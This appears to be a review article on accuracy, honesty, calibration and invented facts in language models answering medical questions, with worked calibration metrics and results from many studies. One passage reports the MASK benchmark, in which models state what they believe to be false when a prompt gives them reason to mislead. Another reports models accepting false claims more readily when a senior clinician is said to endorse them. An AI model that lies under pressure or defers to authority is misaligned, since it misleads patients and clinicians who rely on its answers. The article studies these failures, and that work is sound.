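# Truthfulness, calibration and confident fabrication in language models answering clinical questions

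## What do accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration mean for a clinical answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Patients ask these programs about symptoms and medicines, and clinicians ask them about doses, diagnoses and guidelines. Many of the answers are right, but others contain invented details that readers can seldom detect from the wording.

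*Black Box Warning*, an article on consultation in infectious diseases, describes a case in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for a plan to manage cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan was orderly and detailed, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs at once, which a randomised trial had already shown raises mortality in these patients compared with waiting. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the case does not show how often current models make errors.

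A doctor reading that plan could object that the advice is false, that the model had the correct advice stored but gave the wrong advice anyway, or that the tone gave no sign of a possible mistake. Researchers test for these faults separately, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### How a model writes an answer and how researchers mark it

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the question and what it has already written, then adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, a setting that developers can change, controls how often the model passes over the likeliest token, and a random seed determines the draw. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs. No step in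 this process checks a finished sentence against a drug label or a trial report. Developers can attach a search tool, but the text it retrieves is only added to the text from which the model continues. A token's probability measures how likely it is to come next, not whether the statement is true, so a false sentence can consist entirely of very likely tokens.

Most medical question sets are multiple-choice exams with an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the key. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of more than 194,000 questions at the level of an undergraduate medical degree. They asked each model to explain its answer and give the letter of the correct option, then compared the letter with the key.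 In a second prompt, they showed the model its own answer and asked for a number from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain), which is the model's stated confidence.

Only the letter of the chosen option counts toward the score. An answer with an explanation full of errors loses no marks if it ends in the right option, and an abstention (declining to answer, or replying that the information is insufficient) scores zero, just as a wrong letter does.

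### Truthful, honest, lying

Accuracy is a score on a set of questions. Truthfulness and honesty concern what a speaker is prepared to assert. A truthful speaker asserts only what is true; an honest one asserts only what it takes to be true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write both as logical conditions on every statement S, and add a property that links them, being undeluded:

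$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,\bigl(\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\bigr)$$
$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,\bigl(\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\bigr)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,\bigl(\text{believes}(S)\Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\bigr)$$

A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. An honest system whose beliefs are false will sincerely state falsehoods. Evans and colleagues also point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements is honest, undeluded and truthful. A medical model that declined every question would be perfectly truthful but useless, so a count of false statements means little without a count of abstentions.

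Lying is different from stating a falsehood. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. The entry's example is the prisoner in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, who tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. Conversely, someone who sincerely reports weapons that do not exist says something false without lying. Not all philosophers accept the traditional definition. *Lying and Deception* notes that several have dropped the requirement of an intention to deceive, and the encyclopedia records others who would count a true statement as a lie if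 the speaker chose it to mislead. On the traditional view, such a statement is only paltering, which means misleading someone by saying something true. A chatbot that answered a question about a drug's safety with a true remark about its popularity would be paltering at worst, and checking the remark for factual errors would not reveal the problem.

The advice on cryptococcal meningitis meets the definition of a lie only if GPT-3.5 believed the advice was false, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything. Two groups of researchers have dealt with this problem in opposite ways.

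Evans and colleagues define lying without reference to belief. In their sense, an AI system lies when it makes a false statement that was strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. They suggest testing for this by imagining whether the statement would change if the facts were different, and whether it would change if something else benefited the speaker. If a company trained a chatbot to sell a supplement, and its claims changed with the sales figures but not with the trial results, the chatbot would be lying in this sense whether or not it believed anything. The bad advice from GPT-3.5 would probably not qualify, because nobody has shown who or what gained from it.

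*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps belief in the definition and measures it. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when not pressed to answer otherwise, provided that the answer is consistent across related questions. The researchers ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. Separately, they put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. A second language model then identifies the answer that the first commits to in each reply, and software compares the results. A mismatch counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not. Nor does a reply from a model whose neutral answers contradict one another, because the researchers class that model as having no belief on the matter.

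With this procedure, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The figures are rough. The questions were not medical, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the automatic verdict matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of 150 test cases. Ren and colleagues also built the intention to mislead into their scenarios and did not check for it in the replies. Even so, it would be odd for the two correlations to have opposite signs if honesty and accuracy were the same thing.

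Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems, largely because outsiders can check it. A pharmacist with a formulary can establish whether a dose is wrong without any theory of machine belief, whereas a developer could escape an honesty test by building a system too opaque for anyone to interpret. They add that a system could also be honest while saying false things. If training rewards a convenient falsehood and punishes any mismatch between statement and belief, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. And in a product with many parts, one part can sincerely pass on another's error. Since no system can be right every time, their working standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A claim that is more likely true than false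 could still breach this standard if its wording suggested much more certainty than the claim deserved.

Ren and colleagues object that tests of truthfulness mostly measure how much a model knows, so a more knowledgeable model appears more honest. This objection and the argument for checking truth both seem sound, because they serve different purposes. A wrong dose harms a patient equally whatever caused it, which favours checking for truth. But whoever has to repair the system needs to know the cause. Better medical training data will correct a mistaken belief, but it may not help a model that gives the right dose when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure.

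Medical papers do not keep to these distinctions. *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, a study of the risks of language models in medicine, uses "truthfulness" to mean delivering accurate and reliable information, and includes under it both hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. To interpret a "truthfulness" or "honesty" score, readers have to find out what the researchers compared with what.

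### One question, several answers

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Another mutant form is G12D. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" to show a model answering correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, under identical instructions. The same question can illustrate the other cases. In the table, "belief" means a stable answer to neutral questions, following Ren and colleagues.

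| What the model does | Is the statement true? | Does it match the model's belief? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers G12C on every run, with 99% confidence | Yes | Yes | Truthful and honest |
| Answers G12D on every run, however neutral the wording | No | Yes | An honest mistake |
| Answers G12C to neutral questions, but G12D when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead | No | No | A lie |
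| Answers G12C on this run and G12D on the next | Yes, this time | There is no stable belief | True by luck |
| Answers G12C and cites a trial report that does not exist | The target is, the citation is not | Not clear without further questions | A right answer with a fabrication in it |
| Replies that it does not know | It asserts nothing about the drug | – | Abstention |

An exam answer key scores these rows badly. The well-founded answer, the lucky answer and the answer with the invented trial all get full marks. The honest mistake, the lie and the abstention all score zero, though a clinician would much prefer the abstention. Like Sartre's prisoner, a model can also lie and be marked correct. This happens if its neutral answers are all G12D but it gives G12C, the correct answer, in order to mislead.

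Some questions contain a false premise, which is an untrue detail that the asker has put in, such as a disease that does not exist. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes one family of errors in which a model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it in its answer, and compares them with people's answers to a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer two, although they know that it was Noah's ark.

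### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

Most of the literature calls the invented trial report a hallucination, but the word has no settled meaning. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds that definitions vary between publications and sometimes contradict one another. It separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's source or instructions. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues define the term much more broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. Their definition covers outdated references and incomplete chains of reasoning as well as fabricated guidelines. Published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things. *Artificial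 intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their numbers, partly because their definitions of hallucination differed.

Some clinicians dislike the metaphor of hallucination itself. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" as a more exact one, borrowing the neurological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. *Confabulation* (2024) collects the reasons for the change: a hallucination is a kind of perception, and a language model perceives nothing; the word can also stigmatise people with psychiatric illness; and "confabulation" does not imply malice. The new term still compares a program to a patient, however. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* takes that comparison further than most papers and finds the resemblance to the clinical symptoms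 superficial.

Two technical definitions of "confabulation" are close to opposites. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. This excludes misconceptions learned from bad data and lies told for a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines a confabulation as an error that persists whatever the seed or temperature. Asking the sotorasib question ten times and looking for disagreement can catch the arbitrary kind of error but not the persistent kind, which the model will repeat in the same words each time.

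Other critics reject both terms and prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage they rely on, in which a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say something true. These critics argue that a language model is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has any, they are to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, because developers designed it for that. On this view, its correct answers are bullshit as well as its wrong ones.

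In reply, Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that this critique has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and that its rhetoric harms education by getting in the way of sensible rules for using the tools. The premise about design can also be doubted. It fits a program that only predicts text better than one that developers have trained further on human judgements of what is true, a method that Evans and colleagues already listed in 2021. The critique does describe the lucky answer about sotorasib fairly well. But no error rate can be derived from it, because a program that is indifferent to truth could be right nearly always or hardly ever.

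"Fabrication" is the plainer word for a specific, plausible detail that the model invented, such as a dose, a disease or a citation. The word can suggest an intention to deceive, which is not meant here. One advantage of the term is that some fabrications can be confirmed, as when a librarian checks whether a cited paper exists.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and correctness over many answers, so no single answer in the table can show it. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days, and one dry day doesn't show whether the forecast is calibrated. A model is overconfident if its average confidence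 is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or compute it from token probabilities.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the *n* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving a bin more weight the more answers it holds:

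$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability *p* that the model gave for being right and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

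Zero is the best value on both measures. A third property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three imaginary models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and assigns 99% confidence to every answer. Model B gets 80 right. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. Model C also gets 80 right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer.

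| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
| C | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

A has one bin, with a gap of 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, and its Brier score is 0.90 × 0.01² + 0.10 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098. B has a gap of zero in both bins, since 57 out of 60 is 95% and 23 out of 40 is 57.5%. Its squared errors add up to 2.85 for the confident answers and 9.775 for the hesitant ones, so its Brier score is 12.625 / 100 ≈ 0.126. C's Brier score is 0.80 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.16.

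So B is perfectly calibrated and still has a worse Brier score than A, which is overconfident on every question. The reason shows when the Brier score is split into parts. Write *a* for overall accuracy. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence value, the score equals

$$a(1-a)\;+\;\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2\;-\;\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2$$

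The first term depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. The second adds a penalty for miscalibration, and the third subtracts a credit for sorting answers into better and worse groups. A starts from 0.09, and its overconfidence adds only 0.0081. B starts from 0.16 and has no miscalibration penalty, but its credit of about 0.034 still leaves it with the worse score. Someone who ranked the two by Brier score alone would favor A for its accuracy and would not learn that it gave all ten of its wrong answers with 99% confidence.

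The ECE has a different limitation. A model can reach an ECE of zero by learning its average accuracy and reporting that number as its confidence in every answer. B and C both get a perfect zero, but C's confidence never changes, so it can't help identify which answers are wrong. A's confidence can't either.

Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence to fifty answers, all of them right, and 95% to fifty others, of which forty are right. A bin from 80% to 100% holds all hundred answers, with average confidence and accuracy both at 90%, so the ECE is zero. Bins narrow enough to separate the two groups give an ECE of 0.15 and show that the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

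The ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that answered every question correctly and reported 90% confidence each time would have an ECE of 0.10 and no wrong recommendations. Boie and colleagues, who found that overconfidence varied between models and specialties, are therefore wrong to read an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions. A certainty rating of 80 also need not mean a probability of 80%. They calculated confidence by dividing each model's 0-to-100 rating by 100, but they warn that vendors' training may lead models to use that scale differently.

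How useful the three models are to a clinician depends on how the clinician uses their confidence. If the clinician checks nothing, A is the best, with 10 errors against 20 each for B and C. Suppose instead that the clinician looks up every answer with confidence below 60%, and that looking up an answer always exposes an error. The clinician then looks up 40 of B's answers and catches 17 of its 20 errors, missing 3. A and C have no answers below 60%, so the clinician misses all 10 of A's errors and all 20 of C's.

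## How often do models state invented medical facts?

Published rates range from under 2% of answers to nearly 90%, and a single experiment can produce both figures. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained something they counted as a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained an error they judged could change a patient's treatment. When the question contained no invented details, 1.8% of answers had such an error.

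Most of the drop from 89.8% to 13.0% comes from leaving out citations that the researchers could not confirm. The further drop to 1.8% comes from the questions, because 45 of the 100 mentioned something that does not exist. An invented fact can come from the user, a document the model reads, or the model itself. Researchers use different tests for each, and the rate from one test is a poor predictor of the rates from the others.

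### False details in the question

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) built 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". A good reply would point out that the term is unfamiliar. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it instead elaborated on the term, for instance by explaining what a high test result might mean.

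Six models produced 5,400 replies. When the prompt contained no warning, they elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. When the researchers added a line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. The published range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods" therefore cannot include the replies to the prompt with the warning.

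The warning cut errors by a third on average across models, although one of the senior researchers says in Mount Sinai's press release on this work, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, that it cut them nearly in half. A third is a large reduction for one line of text, but even with the warning, GPT-4o elaborated on fictions in almost a quarter of cases. The warning may also make models doubt real tests and real diseases, which this experiment could not detect because every case contained something invented.

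Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations, so random sampling was probably not their main cause. Models hallucinated slightly more often on short versions of the cases than on long versions with the same medical content.

Allaf and Ozcan asked directly about a made-up item in 20 questions and put one inside a realistic clinical question in another 25, for example by listing a made-up bracket system among real ones. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 29.0% of answers to the direct questions and 24.8% of answers to the realistic ones, so hiding the made-up item made little difference. The models seldom expressed doubt on these 45 questions. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, hedged in 42.2% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in 8.9%.

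The models tended to fail on the same questions, which suggests that asking a second model would be a weak safeguard. But part of this overlap comes from the researchers' scoring rules, which counted invented protocols, the most common type of serious error, only on questions that contained an invention. An answer counted as elaborating on an invention if it had at least 500 characters and matched none of 36 hedging patterns. As written, this rule could include a long answer that flatly denied the product existed. Two people who coded 50 answers by hand agreed on every fabricated appliance, protocol and attribution, but each type appeared only three to six times.

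The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes a study in npj Digital Medicine in which models at first complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

### False advice in notes and posts

A made-up blood test has no correct interpretation for a model to learn, whereas a model may have read the correct advice about a real illness many times. Omar and a partly different team tested models on false advice about real illnesses in a second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026.

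*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* tested models on three sets of text. Two physicians took real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, and inserted one false recommendation into each. Physicians also chose 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third set consisted of simulated cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so a model that accepted a false claim had missed it despite being told to look for errors. A model might miss more when someone asks only for a summary of a discharge note.

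Language models accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false statements overall, and the worst model accepted 63.6%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it almost always refused to answer.

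Accounts of the study differ on its size. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* includes a text credited to The Lancet that gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The journal article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives the same figures, so 20 is the better-supported number of models.

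Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told the press that for these models it matters less whether a claim is correct than how it is written. The gap between notes and posts does not establish this, because the two sets contained different claims. Forum myths circulate widely, so a model's training data may include rebuttals of them. The data are less likely to include rebuttals of advice that a physician made up for the experiment, such as avoiding citrus before laboratory tests. Klang's explanation also fits the simulated cases poorly, since physicians wrote them and the models still accepted few of their false claims. A cleaner test would put the same claim into both a note and a post.

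There is better evidence that the wording of the prompt matters, because here the researchers kept the content the same. When the prompt said many people supported a claim, acceptance fell from almost a third to about an eighth. Acceptance rose when the prompt said a senior clinician had endorsed the claim, and when it warned of serious consequences if the claim were ignored. Doctors who mention their seniority when asking a model to check something may therefore get a less critical answer.

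The overall figure of 32% averages results from very different models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models with additional medical training did worse than general ones, so a product labelled as medical won't necessarily catch such errors.

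### A disease that researchers invented

Misinformation can also reach a model through its training data or search results. In 2024 a team of researchers invented a condition called bixonimania, supposedly red, irritated eyes caused by too much screen time, and put fabricated studies of it online. The studies named a nonexistent university, and one line stated that the entire paper was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that within weeks chatbots were citing the condition as real and mentioning it when users described matching symptoms. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* give similar accounts.

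People invented this disease and the chatbots repeated it, so the models did not fabricate it in the sense used above. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the hoax also fooled three researchers in India, who cited the fake papers as genuine in an article that the journal Cureus later retracted.

The bixonimania episode shows that models can state invented medical facts, but one disease is not enough to estimate how often they do. The case was also unusually hard in one respect, because there were no reliable sources on bixonimania to contradict the false ones, while a search for a common illness returns many.

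### Invented citations

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) checked all 115 references in 30 short medical papers that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the study. According to Allaf and Ozcan's summary, 47% of the references were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate.

The problem persists in later models. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on literature reviews in mental health. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* covered rosacea, a common skin disease. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covered the intensive care of patients with brain injury, stroke and similar conditions. The table gives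 their results beside those of Bhattacharyya and colleagues and of Allaf and Ozcan.

| Subject | Model | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Various medical topics | ChatGPT-3.5 | 47% fabricated |
| Mental health | GPT-4o | 19.9% fabricated |
| Rosacea | ChatGPT-5.2 | 18.2% to 50.0% fabricated |
| Rosacea | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0% to 58.3% fabricated |
| Neurocritical care | DeepSeek-V3 | 8% fabricated |
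| Neurocritical care | GPT-5.3 | 27% fabricated |
| Neurocritical care | Grok-4 | 50% fabricated |
| Orthodontics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% not found |
| Orthodontics | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% not found |
| Orthodontics | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% not found |
| Orthodontics | GPT-4o | 32.0% not found |
| Orthodontics | Llama 3.3 | 48.9% not found |

The rate of citation errors varies widely by subject. In the mental health reviews, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In neurocritical care, Grok-4 made no citation errors on dangerously raised pressure in the skull, but every one of its outputs on the related topic of brain monitoring contained an error. A clinician who checks a few references on a familiar subject could therefore place too much trust in references on other subjects.

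Newer models are not reliably better. DeepSeek-V3 was the oldest of the three models in the neurocritical care test and did best by a wide margin. 23% of its outputs had at least one citation error (a wrong detail or a fabrication), compared with 69% for GPT-5.3.

In the orthodontic study, a reference that the researchers could not find may still exist, because neither of their two databases reliably covers books, guidelines or preprints. However, they also looked up 143 DOIs, the permanent identifiers that link to articles, from answers in which they had confirmed no citations, and none of the DOIs existed. The shares in the table may even be too low, because database requests failed for 24% to 43% of citations, depending on the model. Without those citations, the share not found rises to about 21% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 69% for Llama 3.3.

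A fabricated citation can include a working link. In the mental health study, 33 of GPT-4o's 35 fabricated citations came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Checking a citation therefore requires comparing its title and authors with those on the linked page.

The percentages also don't show how many citations each model gives. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, about five of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, with about one untraceable citation in every two answers. In the rosacea study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named no specific reference for 70% of the questions, which avoids invented citations but leaves readers no sources to check.

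Allaf and Ozcan place invented references in their lowest tier of severity, because a false reference hinders checking without changing the recommended treatment, though they admit that this is a judgement. The ranking seems right when the recommendation is sound and only the reference is false, but less so when a doctor believes the recommendation because of the invented trial.

### Questions from the public

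In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. They published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

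These figures are rates of problematic answers, not of invented facts. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson towards ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters considered completeness as well as accuracy, and looked for false balance, which means presenting an unscientific claim as if it had the same standing as the evidence. An answer could therefore be rated problematic without containing any invented facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer also appears to be mistaken in describing one in five of the wrong answers as dangerous. The study put one in five of all answers in its worst category, which is about two in five of the problematic ones.

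Tiller and colleagues chose fields where misinformation is common and wrote prompts to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice, so the questions were not a sample of what people ask. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which presupposes that there are some. The researchers acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Results were better for vaccines and cancer, but 22% of vaccine answers and 26% of cancer answers were still problematic, according to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026).

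The audit found invented references too. The citations had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The chatbots gave nearly all their answers with confidence and few caveats, and refused only two of 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

Tests with less loaded questions give lower figures. According to the rosacea study, Draelos and colleagues rated 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) of answers to patients' requests for medical advice as problematic, and 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) as unsafe. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) lists failures from a test of chatbots from the same four families. One answer recommended that infants drink water, which can be dangerous for young babies. Another failure, leaving out emergency precautions related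 to miscarriage, was an omission rather than an invention.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found that chatbots made fewer errors than human experts when answering questions about weight-loss surgery. Raters marked 5.36% of the chatbots' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.34% of the experts'. About 2.7% of the chatbots' answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 9.84% of the experts'. The scale counted missing key information as an error, which may have favoured the chatbots if their answers were longer. The comparison is still useful because few of the other studies include one, and error rates are hard to judge without it.

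*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven well-known myths, using two framings, one of them written as if by a convinced believer. All three models rejected every myth, and medical experts found no substantial misinformation in the answers. These models are newer than those in the BMJ Open audit, but the questions were probably also easier, because rebuttals of famous myths are common in training data.

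Models can also make serious diagnostic errors without inventing facts, since the diseases they name are usually real. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on a study in JAMA Network Open that tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical reference work. With limited information about the patient, the models settled on a diagnosis too early and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well once they had fuller information.

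### From a test to everyday use

A test with planted errors measures how often a model fails when an error is present. To get from there to the rate that a typical user meets, one also needs to know how often users' questions contain an error. Write *q* for that share, *r*₁ for the failure rate on questions with an invented detail and *r*₀ for the rate on all other questions. The overall rate is

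$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

In Allaf and Ozcan's results, errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions containing an invention (*r*₁) and 1.8% of answers to ordinary questions (*r*₀). Inventions appeared in 45% of their questions (*q*), which gives the overall rate of 13.0%. If only 5% of real questions contained an invention, the same models would make such errors in about 3% of answers. If 1% did, the rate would be about 2%. These estimates are only illustrative, because *q* has to come from records of what people really ask, not from a stress test. The 1.8% rate is also probably too low, because the coding rules left out any protocol that a model invented unprompted.

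The planted-error rate is still useful when a question might contain a mistake, because patients misremember the names of tests and clinicians copy errors from earlier notes.

Even a low rate of invented facts can affect many people. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites an OpenAI figure that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If one in a hundred of them received an invented fact, that would be more than 2.3 million people a week.

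GPT-4o appeared in several of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the test.

| What the researchers tested in GPT-4o | Result |
|---|---|
| Elaborating on an invented detail in a patient case (Omar and colleagues) | 53% |
| The same, after a one-line caution (Omar and colleagues) | 23% |
| Accepting false advice when asked to find it (Dennstädt) | 10.6% |
| Fabricating a citation in mental health (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*) | 19.9% |
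| Giving an untraceable citation in orthodontics (Allaf and Ozcan) | 32.0% |
| Giving unsafe advice to a patient (Draelos and colleagues) | 13% |

OpenAI revised GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the versions tested may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a range from 10.6% to 53%. The first and third rows both concern false information in the prompt, but the third involved different kinds of falsehoods, and its prompt told the model to look for them.

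The age of the models limits all these figures. The BMJ Open audit was 14 months old when it was published. GPT-4o, the best model in both of Omar's studies, dates from 2024. Allaf and Ozcan collected their answers in May and June 2026, but GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 were already old by then. They also gave the models no search tool. Many people now use chatbots that can search, and a search might expose a fake citation or, as with bixonimania, turn up a fake disease.

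Developers say they have improved their models' health answers since these tests. In April 2026 Meta announced an updated model and said more than 1,000 physicians had helped select training data. OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians, partly to make its models better at recognising uncertainty. Anthropic told reporters that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review decisions about diagnosis and care. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports all three statements without error rates, so they don't show how far error rates have fallen since the tests.

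## Why do models invent an answer instead of saying they do not know?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Missing information explains why the dates were wrong, but not why the model gave a date instead of declining.

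Developers build a model in two stages, and both can contribute to its inventing answers. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into the assistant that patients and clinicians use.

### Errors that pretraining produces

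Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a base model can be expected to make errors even if every training text is true. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors wrote it while at OpenAI.

The proof concerns models that come close to the aim of pretraining, which is to produce each kind of text about as often as people do. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything or only copies out training texts makes no errors, but it doesn't meet this aim.

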